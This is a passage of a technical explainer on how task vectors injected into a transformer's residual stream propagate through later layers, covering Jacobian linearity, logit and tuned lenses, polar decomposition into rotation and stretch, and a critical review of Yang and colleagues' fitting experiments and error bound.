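# How task information travels through transformer layers: near-linear propagation, rotation and scaling in the residual stream

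## The residual stream, task vectors and three senses of "linear"

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current large language models, pass their input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer includes operations that can't be reduced to multiplying by a matrix. Since 2023 researchers have known that adding a single vector to a model's internal state partway through the stack can make the model carry out a task, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) reported that the remaining layers act on such a vector very nearly as a single matrix would. In their account, the matrix mainly rotates a vector added at an early layer toward the directions that represent the task's possible answers, and mainly changes the length of one added at a late layer.

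If the account is right, researchers can study a model's inner workings by analyzing a matrix, which is far easier than analyzing thirty nonlinear layers. The account is easy to misread, though, because the literature uses "linear" for several properties that do not follow from one another.

### How a hidden state moves through the layers

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which the layers modify one after another. Researchers call this changing vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer a hidden state.

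Each layer, or block, computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l, and f stands for everything the block computes. The first term on the right is the skip connection, which carries the old hidden state past the block unchanged. The notation omits that f also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens in the prompt, which becomes important later.

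In the standard design, f has two parts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The attention part adds its output first, then the feed-forward part takes the new sum as its input and adds its own output. A hidden state therefore equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks below. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this fact, and treats the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

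They also pointed out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the model's behavior. This means that no single coordinate of the stream has a special meaning, and a vector's direction matters only relative to the model's matrices. Rotating one layer by itself would change the behavior, because neighboring layers share the same coordinates through the skip connection, which adds each hidden state directly to the next update. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a vector has turned between layer 8 and layer 30.

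Only attention passes information from one token to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which multiplies every hidden state by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The inner product of the current token's query and another token's key is a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stressed that a head's choice of source tokens is separate from the content it moves. The content depends only on the product of the output and value matrices, called the head's OV circuit. With the weights held fixed, a hidden state h contributes its weight times the OV matrix times h to the head's output.

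The feed-forward part treats each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The original transformer used an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gate instead, computing two sets of numbers from the hidden state and multiplying one by the other.

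### What "linear" means, and which steps break it

A map F is linear if F(u + v) = F(u) + F(v) and F(cu) = cF(u) for all vectors u and v and any number c. Every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces can be written as multiplication by a matrix, and applying several in a row is the same as multiplying by the product of their matrices. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant vector, F(u) = Au + b. It isn't strictly linear unless b = 0, but the constant cancels when we subtract two outputs, F(u + d) − F(u) = Ad. We can therefore treat an affine map as linear when we care only about how adding a vector to the input changes the output.

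Three steps in a transformer fail even this weaker standard.

- The activation function or gate. With the activation that zeroes negative numbers, 1 goes to 1 and −1 goes to 0, while their sum, 0, goes to 0 and not to 1.
- The attention softmax. Doubling all the scores does not double the weights, which must still add up to one. It concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores.
- Normalization. Before the attention part and again before the feed-forward part, most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size, so that doubling the hidden state leaves the result practically unchanged.

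*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same three obstacles. Normalization is, in theory, the least serious. Elhage and colleagues noted that it can be absorbed into the neighboring matrices, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. That factor is harmless as long as it stays roughly constant, but adding a large vector can change it considerably.

### Task vectors

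Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. For example, a model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow". A zero-shot prompt contains the query but no examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses the examples in its prompt into one vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. They used a dummy query so that the saved vector couldn't contain the answer to the real one. Over 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, the transplant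 kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without it reached 10 to 20 percent. The transplanted vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the task of giving the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from the task of capitalizing a letter, the model capitalized correctly 77 percent of the time.

Overwriting a hidden state is the same as adding the difference between the new state and the old one. That difference is one standard form of task vector. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built theirs from attention heads. They gave the model prompts with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For the 28-layer GPT-J, they summed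 the average outputs of the ten most effective heads. Adding this sum at layer 9 raised average zero-shot accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, while adding the average of the hidden states achieved only 9.5 percent. Instead of extracting task vectors, Yang and colleagues found them by gradient descent. These are called learned task vectors.

Todd and colleagues found that their vectors had much less effect when added in late layers. They took this as a sign that the vectors "do not simply act linearly" but trigger nonlinear computations in later layers, which would contradict the idea of near-linear transport. However, a stack of purely linear layers could produce the same drop, because a vector added late skips the matrices of earlier layers, which may be the ones that would have turned it into a useful direction. Settling the question requires directly testing sums and multiples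 of the vectors, or a fitted matrix.

Later work has narrowed the range of tasks for which one vector is enough. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the transplant in Google's Gemma 3 models and again found that middle layers work best. Usable vectors formed almost only at the token just before the answer, although a simple classifier could also recognize the task from other tokens. On 2 of 14 simple tasks, counting colors and counting fruit in a short list, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that task vectors arise in small transformers trained from scratch on regression problems, but are often weak or mixed with information about the query. The evidence about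 how task vectors travel therefore comes mostly from short, simple tasks in large pretrained models.

The term "task vector" originally meant a direction in the space of a model's weights, found by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The task vectors discussed here are in the residual stream, and using them does not change the weights.

### From hidden states to words

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, equal to the inner product of the normalized hidden state with that token's row. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the rows for "positive" and "negative" are the label directions. Ignoring the final normalization, a vector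 that reaches the last layer adds exactly its inner product with the "positive" row to the logit of "positive".

An inner product depends on both the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 with a label direction is a marked alignment, though it would be a weak one in two dimensions.

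The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would predict if forced to decode at that layer. Hendel and colleagues used the same kind of projection on their task vectors, and for French-to-English translation the ten highest-ranked tokens included "English", which did not appear in the prompt.

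*U-Space* (2026) notes that the logit lens in effect treats the remaining layers as the identity map, as if they changed nothing. This approximation works better for some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to features being represented differently from layer to layer. If a task vector decodes to nonsense in an early layer, the logit lens therefore can't show whether the vector lacks information about the answers or holds it in a direction that later layers have yet to rotate.

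### Three claims under one word

Stating the different linearity claims exactly takes one more tool. Fix a prompt, and let F be the map from the hidden state of the last token at layer l to its hidden state at the top. The Jacobian J of F is the matrix of its derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th output number changes with the j-th input number. For a small added vector d,

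F(h + d) ≈ F(h) + Jd.

The change in the output, F(h + d) − F(h), is the perturbation at the top layer. In one dimension, the Jacobian is the ordinary slope. The function F(h) = h² has slope 2 at h = 1 and slope 6 at h = 3, so the same small perturbation is multiplied by about 2 at h = 1 and about 6 at h = 3.

Three claims about transformers then need separate names.

- *State-to-state linearity.* Over many different prompts, one matrix, perhaps with a constant vector, predicts the hidden states of a later layer from those of an earlier one.
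- *One-prompt linearity.* With the prompt held fixed, a small vector added at one layer arrives at a later layer multiplied by a matrix. Another prompt may have another matrix.
- *Task-wide linearity.* One matrix describes what becomes of an added vector in every prompt of a task, including vectors strong enough to change the model's answer.

On a single prompt, any differentiable function is approximately linear in the added vector if that vector is small enough. A claim of one-prompt linearity is therefore informative only if it states how large the vector can be. This matters for task vectors, which are by design large enough to change the output.

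State-to-state linearity does not imply task-wide linearity. In a toy model, the hidden state has two numbers, x and y, and the upper layers turn (x, y) into (x, xy). If all ordinary prompts produce y = 0, every hidden state (x, 0) comes out unchanged, and the identity matrix predicts the later states perfectly. But if we add a small amount s to the second number, the output becomes (x, xs). This response is linear in s within any single prompt, but s is unchanged when x = 1 and tripled when x = 3, so no single matrix describes the response across prompts. This can also happen in real transformers, because gates multiply signals together and an added vector can easily point in a direction that ordinary hidden states seldom take.

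Conversely, suppose the upper layers keep the last token's hidden state and add a vector fetched from earlier tokens, which differs between prompts. Any vector injected into the hidden state before these layers then passes through unchanged in every prompt, so task-wide linearity holds exactly. But the last token's hidden state before these layers does not determine its state after them, so state-to-state linearity can fail badly.

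Task-wide linearity implies one-prompt linearity if a single matrix describes the effect of adding vectors in every direction, down to very small ones, for all prompts of a task. That matrix must then be the Jacobian at each of those prompts. Testing only a few vectors close to one task vector does not establish this full form of task-wide linearity.

In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed that when a prompt contains examples, the output of a single attention head equals w times its output with the examples masked, plus a vector b. Here w is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and b is the contribution from the examples. The result covers individual heads, not the entire stack of layers. It is exact for each input because w and b are computed from that input. To get one rule for a whole task, Xiong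 and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of inputs, which made the rule approximate. The approximation worked well in their tests because w and b varied little within a task, an empirical property of trained models that does not follow from the algebra alone.

Averaging Jacobians raises the same issue, because an average always exists, however much the individual matrices differ, and may not describe any particular prompt well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averaged Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts to separate a model's general tendencies from how it uses a concept in one context. It then replaced the identity matrix that the logit lens assumes with this average. The replacement may not improve on the identity in every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all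 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

Yang and colleagues fitted two different matrices. The one for the task-wide claim maps added vectors to the changes they cause at the top layer. The one for the state-to-state claim maps whole hidden states to whole hidden states. A good fit for either matrix is little evidence that the other fits well.

The word "linear" also appears in two related ideas. As Barez and colleagues word it, the linear representation hypothesis holds that a direction in the model's internal space can effectively represent a concept. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. The first idea concerns how a model stores information at one layer, and the second concerns how a task vector forms. Neither describes what later layers do to a task vector.

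### Splitting a matrix into a stretch and a rotation

When a matrix W represents a stack of layers, the polar decomposition separates its effect into a stretch and a rotation. Any real square matrix can be written as W = QS. The factor S is symmetric and lengthens or shortens vectors along a set of perpendicular axes, without reversing any of them. The factor Q is a rotation, or a rotation combined with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Since W multiplies a vector from the left, the stretch acts first. S is the matrix square root of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. If W sends some direction to zero, Q is not unique, because W does not fully determine how Q acts on that direction.

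If W is the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1, 0), then WᵀW is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, so S is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. S leaves the first coordinate unchanged and doubles the second. The other factor, Q, has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and rotates vectors a quarter turn counterclockwise.

The stretch S leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged, and the quarter turn takes it to (0, 1). Its length stays at 1 and its cosine similarity with the starting vector falls from 1 to 0, so the change comes entirely from rotation.

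For the vector (1, 1), both factors change the direction. The stretch gives (1, 2), and the quarter turn takes that to (−2, 1). The length grows from about 1.41 to about 2.24, and the vector turns by about 108 degrees in total, 18 from the stretch and 90 from the rotation. A symmetric stretch preserves a vector's direction only if it scales every axis along which the vector has a component by the same factor. A cosine computed between a vector and its image under Q alone therefore leaves out any turning from the stretch.

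## Can one matrix stand in for the layers a task vector passes through?

Yang and colleagues tested task-wide linearity by fitting a matrix to the effects of one task vector and then using the matrix to design another. If the matrix describes the upper layers well, the designed vector should also make the model perform the task. They trained their own task vectors because the test requires a vector that works at every depth, and extracted task vectors lose most of their effect in late layers.

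### Training a vector instead of extracting it

A learned task vector θ has as many numbers as a hidden state, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Given a zero-shot prompt x with correct answer y, Yang and colleagues add θ to the last token's hidden state at one layer and compute the loss

−log p(y | x, θ).

The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts a single θ to reduce the loss across all prompts of the task. Each round of training used up to 100 labeled prompts. Training ended after ten rounds, or earlier if accuracy on separate validation prompts failed to improve twice in a row.

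They tested the method on seven tasks. Three came from Todd and colleagues: naming a country's capital, giving a word's first letter in upper case, and finding antonyms. The other four were standard classification datasets, including SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vectors reached an average accuracy of 83.49 percent, compared with 37.80 percent for vectors extracted from hidden states, as in Hendel and colleagues, and 37.30 percent for function vectors. Ordinary prompts with eight examples scored slightly below 80 percent.

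Some of this advantage is expected, because gradient descent optimizes θ directly for correct answers on labeled prompts, while an extracted vector can only summarize what the model has computed from the examples it was given. The late-layer results matter more for the linearity question. The learned vectors outperformed both kinds of extracted vector at every layer, with the widest gap near the top. Their accuracy declined with depth but remained well above zero, so the upper layers can still use a suitable vector at depths where extracted ones fail.

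The accuracy of learned vectors also depends less on where they are added. When Yang and colleagues added them to the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, accuracy was still 78.39 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for both kinds of extracted vector. In Llama 3 70B, adding a learned vector halfway through the layers raised average accuracy from 2.51 to 78.18 percent.

Two further results suggest that much of a learned vector's effect comes from promoting the task's answer words. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task and found that vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, while vectors for different tasks did not, except that the vectors for two tasks sharing the answers "true" and "false" were moderately aligned. They also applied the vector for capitals to the other six tasks, none of which has capital cities as answers, and accuracy on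 SST-2 was 0.00 percent. The correct word must have had to outscore the whole vocabulary, because guessing between only "positive" and "negative" would have been right about half the time.

### Fitting a matrix and designing a substitute

Yang and colleagues ran the linear test on SST-2. In the notation below, u₊ and u₋ are the label directions for "positive" and "negative", and matrices multiply vectors from the left. For each layer l, the procedure has six steps:

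1. Train a task vector θ for layer l.
2. For each sample prompt i, draw a random vector zᵢ, scale it to half the length of θ, and form the noisy vector θᵢ = θ + zᵢ.
3. Run the prompt once with θᵢ added at layer l and once without it, and record the difference Δᵢ between the last token's two final hidden states.
4. Find the matrix W that makes the sum of ‖Wθᵢ − Δᵢ‖² over all prompts as small as possible, with a mild penalty on large entries (weight decay).
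5. Compute the substitute vector s = Wᵀu₊ + Wᵀu₋ and rescale it to the length of θ.
6. Add s at layer l in place of θ, run the real model, and measure its accuracy.

The fifth step follows from what W is supposed to do. If adding a vector v at layer l changes the final hidden state by Wv, then, ignoring the final normalization, it changes the logit of "positive" by the inner product of u₊ with Wv, which equals the inner product of Wᵀu₊ with v. Wᵀu₊ is therefore the label direction pulled back to layer l, and among all vectors of a given length, the one parallel to it raises the logit of "positive" the most. Among vectors of its own length, the sum s raises the total of the two logits the most.

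A pulled-back direction Wᵀu can be perpendicular to the label direction u. For example, if W has rows (0, −2) and (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), then Wᵀu = (1, 0), which W maps to u. Yang and colleagues have this kind of transport in mind for early layers, and they later split W into a rotation and a stretch to look for it.

Without the noise in the second step, the test would be circular. Every prompt would supply the same input, θ, so the data would only reflect what the layers do to that vector. Yang and colleagues derived that the solution in this case is, up to a positive factor, the rank-one matrix b̄θᵀ, where b̄ is the average change in the final hidden state. This matrix sends every vector to a multiple of b̄, and its transpose sends every label direction to a multiple of θ. If θ raises the two label logits on average, the substitute vector after rescaling would be θ again, and the test would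 compare θ with itself.

The noise gives the fit only a little information about directions other than θ. It is half as long as θ and spread over 4,096 dimensions, so its typical component in any one direction is about 0.8 percent of θ's length. According to the covariance that Yang and colleagues computed for the noisy vectors, the average squared component along θ is about 16,000 times as large as along any perpendicular direction. The fit therefore has far better information about what happens to θ than about anything else, and the substitute s may still contain a good deal of θ. The cosine similarity between s and θ would show how much. If it is low, the test is demanding, because W would have predicted the effect of a vector well outside the region it was fitted on. Two perpendicular vectors of the same length are about 1.4 times that length apart, and the noise reached only half a length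 from θ.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the substitute matched the trained vector's accuracy at all but a few layers. Yang and colleagues repeated the test in seven other models: four more Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B. They again found near-perfect agreement at all but a few layers, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model or layer.

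### A matrix for whole hidden states

In the second test, of state-to-state linearity, Yang and colleagues fitted another matrix to predict the last token's final hidden state from its hidden state at layer l, after the task vector had been added. They again used noisy vectors for the fit. They then applied the matrix to a separate set of hidden states that contained θ without noise, decoded the result with the unembedding, and counted correct answers. At intermediate layers, this was substantially more accurate than decoding the same hidden states directly with the logit lens. The seven other models showed the same pattern.

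Researchers had built such layer-to-output translators before, for ordinary text. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023 in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, has one affine map per layer. According to its documentation, *Tuned Lens*, the maps are used because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. Training brings each map's predicted word probabilities as close as possible to the full model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, meaning they gave higher probability to the words that actually followed. In GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for an example text even before layer 21.

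*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used linear maps to convert intermediate hidden states of GPT-2 and BERT into final ones. These maps predicted the model's output better than decoding the intermediate states directly, and often recovered it from early layers. A follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), used much more restricted maps. It fitted them by minimizing squared error on pairs of hidden states taken at random token positions, and gave each map a bottleneck of 1 percent of the hidden width, which is 16 numbers in a model with hidden states of 1,600.

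Yang and colleagues' second matrix resembles these shortcuts in form and in its squared-error objective, but its task is easier. The shortcuts have to handle ordinary text, with all its possible next words, while the SST-2 matrix only has to handle prompts of one format whose final states should all decode to one of two words. Because every input contains θ, the matrix can use it as a constant term and map it to the average final state, which already favors the two label words. The matrix then needs only a direction at layer l that separates positive from negative reviews. A linear classifier could supply that direction without reproducing what the skipped layers compute.

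The logit lens is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows only that a fitted matrix describes the skipped layers better than the identity matrix does, not how closely the fitted matrix approximates those layers. The tuned lens's developers went further and checked that the features with the most influence on the lens's predictions also strongly influenced the model's own output. The substitute-vector test addresses the same concern more directly because it sends the designed vector through the real layers.

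### What accuracy on two label words can show

If task-wide linearity held exactly, adding a fixed vector would change the final hidden state by the same amount in every prompt. Ignoring normalization, it would then add the same number to the logit of "positive" for every review, favorable or unfavorable. The vector could raise the logits of both label words or correct a general preference for one of them, but the information that distinguishes one review from another would have to come from the model's processing of the review text.

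Llama 3.1 8B can usually classify SST-2 examples correctly without help when it chooses only between the label words. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 86.8 percent in this setting. Adding an extracted task vector or a function vector raised accuracy by about one point or less, while including 30 examples in the prompt raised it to 94.2 percent. These figures depend on the wording of the prompt, which may have differed from Yang and colleagues'. Still, they suggest that a vector can score well on SST-2 simply by making both label words more likely than any other word.

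The substitute vector is designed for that. It gives "positive" and "negative" equal weight and carries no instruction about which of them fits the review. When it matches θ in accuracy, W has found a direction at layer l from which the real layers produce a large enough increase in the label words. This is causal evidence, but it would be stronger with a comparison to injecting u₊ + u₋ directly. Since s would equal u₊ + u₋ if W were the identity, any difference in accuracy would show how much the fitted matrix contributes.

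The test also uses very little of W. Only the vector Wᵀ(u₊ + u₋) enters the model, so any other matrix that produces the same vector would get the same result. Such a matrix could badly mispredict how the layers transform a vector that makes the model answer in French, or even one that favors "positive" over "negative".

Accuracy also hides errors in magnitude. If the correct word leads its nearest competitor by 5 logits, a linear prediction that is off by 4 in this gap still ranks the correct word first and counts as fully correct. Two vectors can also produce the same accuracy but quite different final hidden states. A direct measure of linearity would be the share of variation in the changes Δ that the matrix reproduces for vectors and prompts left out of the fit. Other researchers use a linearity score of this kind for whole hidden states.

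SST-2 is a favorable case for these reasons. In the capitals task, the right answer is a different word for almost every prompt, so a constant addition to the logits would have to raise many city names together, and the model would still have to pick the right one. We therefore can't infer from success on SST-2's two label words whether the remaining layers act just as linearly on a task vector for capitals.

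### The error bound and the number of prompts

Yang and colleagues supported the experiment with a theorem about how far the effects of θ and s can differ. Let W* be the true linear map from an added vector to the change at the top, which they obtain by linearizing the upper layers with the Jacobian. Let W be the fitted matrix. Since θ and s have the same length,

‖W*θ − W*s‖ ≤ 2‖θ‖·‖W* − W‖ + ‖W(θ − s)‖.

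The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. To derive the inequality, write W* as W plus the fitting error W* − W, and apply each part to θ and to s. The last term contains only known quantities, so researchers can compute it from the fitted matrix. Everything else depends on the fitting error, for which the theorem gives the bound

‖W* − W‖ ≤ [ λ‖W*‖ + C₁‖θ‖B√(n(d + log(1/δ))) ] / [ n‖θ‖²(1/(4d) − C₂√(log(2d/δ)/n)) + λ ].

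Here n is the number of noisy vectors, d the dimension of the hidden state, and λ the strength of the penalty on large entries. B is the largest deviation from linearity in any prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants whose values the theorem leaves open. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, on condition that

n ≥ C₀·d·log(2d/δ)

for a further constant C₀. With d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 49,000 times C₀.

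The experiment had far fewer prompts. Yang and colleagues fitted W on the same SST-2 prompts they used to train the task vector. According to their appendix, they capped the test set at 1,000 examples, took no more training examples than that, and then set some of the training examples aside for validation. Each prompt contributes one noisy vector, so n is below 1,000. If they split SST-2 the way they split the antonyms task, where they kept 60 percent for training, n would be at most 600.

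With fewer vectors than dimensions, the data cannot determine the matrix W. For each of the 4,096 output coordinates, the fit has to find 4,096 coefficients from fewer than 1,000 equations. If the noisy vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost surely are, some matrix reproduces the recorded changes perfectly, however nonlinear the layers are. A good fit on the sample prompts would therefore be no evidence of linearity, and all the evidence has to come from running the substitute through the real model. The data leave W unconstrained in more than 3,000 dimensions, where only the penalty and the details of the optimization determine it. This seriously limits any analysis that uses the whole matrix, including its split into rotation and stretch.

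It also makes the theorem's bound uninformative in this experiment. The proof divides by a quantity that reflects how well the noisy vectors cover the least-covered direction. When n is smaller than d, some directions have no coverage, so this quantity is zero. The bound on the fitting error is then at least ‖W*‖, the error from guessing that W* is the zero matrix.

More prompts would help only slowly. The bracket in the denominator of the published bound is positive only if n exceeds 16·C₂²·d²·log(2d/δ), which is roughly 3 billion vectors for C₂ = 1 and the values above. Meeting the theorem's stated sample condition is therefore not enough to make the bound informative.

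The theorem treats the deviations from linearity as independent random errors with an average of zero. But a large added vector can push the layers away from their linear approximation in the same direction in every prompt. If, for example, normalization shrinks the effect of a strong vector each time, the average error is not zero, and even unlimited data would not remove it. The theorem also assumes that a single W* works for all prompts, which is the property being tested, so it can only describe how well a regression recovers a linear map if one exists.

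### A correlation across layers

To check the theorem, Yang and colleagues tested whether the fitted matrix W can predict at which layers the substitute s works well. For each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they used W to estimate how much θ and s differ in their effect on the two label logits, relative to the effect of θ. In the real model, s tended to be more accurate at layers where this estimated difference was smaller (correlation −0.49, p = 0.004).

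This is evidence that W contains some correct information about the real layers, since an unrelated matrix would not be expected to predict accuracy. The relationship is loose, however, because a correlation of −0.49 accounts for only about 24 percent of the variation in accuracy across layers. The p-value is also too low, because its calculation assumes that the 32 layers are independent observations. Neighboring layers tend to give similar results, since a vector added at layer 10 passes through all the same blocks as one added at layer 11, plus one more.

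Depth could produce part of the correlation. The accuracy of the trained vectors falls toward the top of the model, and a substitute that matches them perfectly will show the same decline. If the estimated difference grows with depth, it will correlate with the substitute's accuracy even if W works equally well at every layer. Comparing the estimated difference with the accuracy the substitute loses relative to θ at the same layer would remove much of this problem.

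The correlation alone is weak evidence of how linear the layers are, because it relates one imperfect measure of W to another. The main evidence is still the substitute's accuracy in eight models, which supports the claim that at most depths a matrix can identify a vector from which the upper layers produce a task's two answer words.

Work by Kwon and colleagues suggests that a low-rank matrix may be enough to produce such a result. They fitted a matrix that predicts, from the final hidden state of a zero-shot prompt, how examples in the prompt would have changed that state. This matrix skips no layers, so it does not test transport, but it has the same dimensions as W and was also fitted to far fewer prompts than dimensions. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over eight classification tasks was 75.2 percent with 256 queries and 72.2 percent with 64. A matrix fitted by their method to 64 queries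 has a rank of at most 64, so it sends all but at most 64 of the 4,096 dimensions to zero.

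## Rotation in early layers, stretching in late ones

Yang and colleagues trained one task vector for layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B and another for layer 24, then followed SST-2 prompts through the remaining layers. The layer 24 vector immediately changed the hidden states in the right way, while the layer 8 vector had no visible effect for several layers. They used their fitted matrix to explain the delay, proposing that the layers in between first have to rotate the early vector toward the label directions.

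### Early vectors take several layers to act

Yang and colleagues tracked the last token's hidden state with three measures at every layer:

- *Logit lens accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct answer at that layer.
- *Logit difference* is the logit of the correct label word minus the logit of the wrong one.
- *Task alignment* is the average cosine similarity between the hidden state and the label directions, whichever label is correct.

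Task alignment shows whether a hidden state favors the task's answer words in general, and the logit difference shows whether it favors the right one. High accuracy requires both. In a companion study, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced the two to different attention heads. Some heads write mainly into the space spanned by the label directions, and others push the hidden state within that space toward the correct label. The paper also calls this push a rotation, but it means the turning of the hidden state when a head adds its output, whereas the polar decomposition concerns the rotation of an injected vector.

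Decoding the vectors with the unembedding shows a similar contrast. In Llama 3 8B, the top ten tokens for the layer-8 vector include fragments such as "tring", "erk" and "uge", while all ten for the layer-24 vector are variants of "positive" and "negative". This is largely the same finding as the difference in timing, because adding a vector that already points toward the label directions raises task alignment immediately, without relying on later layers.

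Extracted vectors can be just as unreadable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested them on 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Even vectors that achieved more than 90 percent accuracy decoded to unrelated tokens, and on average at most 3.5 percent of a vector's top fifty tokens were correct answers. To relate early vectors to answer words, researchers therefore have to account for what later layers do. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) maps the label directions back to the injection layer, then splits a task vector into a part that all labels share and a part that separates the correct label from the others.

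The contrast in decoded words does not hold in every model. The early vector for Llama 2 13B already had both "negative" and "positive" among its top ten tokens. In Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, even the late vectors decoded to unrelated words, such as "registrations" and "Parish". The label words could rank just below the top-ten cutoff, but the results for these two models do not support the idea that late vectors look like label directions.

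Yang and colleagues injected vectors at every second layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the behavior changes between layers 18 and 20. (The plot captions name Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers.) At about the same depth, hidden states from prompts with examples begin to exceed zero-shot ones in logit lens accuracy and task alignment. Learned vectors thus start to act directly on the answer words at about the depth where examples in the prompt start to shift hidden states toward those words.

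Both the early and the late vector moved the hidden states, on these measures, toward the pattern that examples produce. A single matrix can't explain such an improvement in the logit difference. Its constant shift of the two label logits would help on favorable reviews exactly as much as it hurts on unfavorable ones, or the reverse. SST-2 has about as many of each, so the average should hardly move, apart from the rescaling by the final normalization. A clear rise in the average would mean that θ also changes how the model processes the review, an effect that differs between prompts.

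### Applying the rotation alone

Yang and colleagues split the fitted matrix W for each layer into a rotation Q and a stretch S, with W = QS. They then applied only Q to the task vector and compared the result with the label directions. Alignment rose substantially, most of all for vectors from early layers, and early vectors that had decoded to random tokens now decoded to task words. They concluded that early and late vectors work the same way, by steering hidden states toward the answer words.

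They also computed the cosine similarity between θ and Qθ. It rose with depth in all eight models, so Q rotated the vector less the later they injected it. They inferred that rotation fades in deeper layers and stretching becomes the main effect.

The gain in alignment is weak evidence for a rotation, because the fitting method would tend to produce it for any vector that works. In the limit of no noise, the fitted matrix W is a positive multiple of b̄θᵀ, where b̄ is the average change in the final hidden state. WᵀW is then a multiple of θθᵀ, so the stretch only rescales θ and sends every perpendicular direction to zero, and Q must map the direction of θ onto the direction of b̄. A vector that raises the logits of the label words must, on average, change the final hidden state in a direction that aligns with the label directions. Qθ would therefore align with them at every depth, whether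 the layers rotated the vector or wrote the answer anew in response to it.

The noise moves the actual fit away from this limit by an unknown amount. Comparing the alignment of Qθ with that of b̄, which requires no fitted matrix, could show whether the rotation adds anything. If the two alignments are equal, the decomposition has only recovered the vector's average effect.

### Which components turn the vector

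An attention head adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the original vector there, so it can't rotate a vector in place. The perturbation changes direction as these additions accumulate. Injecting θ into the last token's hidden state adds the head's OV matrix times θ to each head's output for that token, scaled by the token's attention weight on itself and by normalization.

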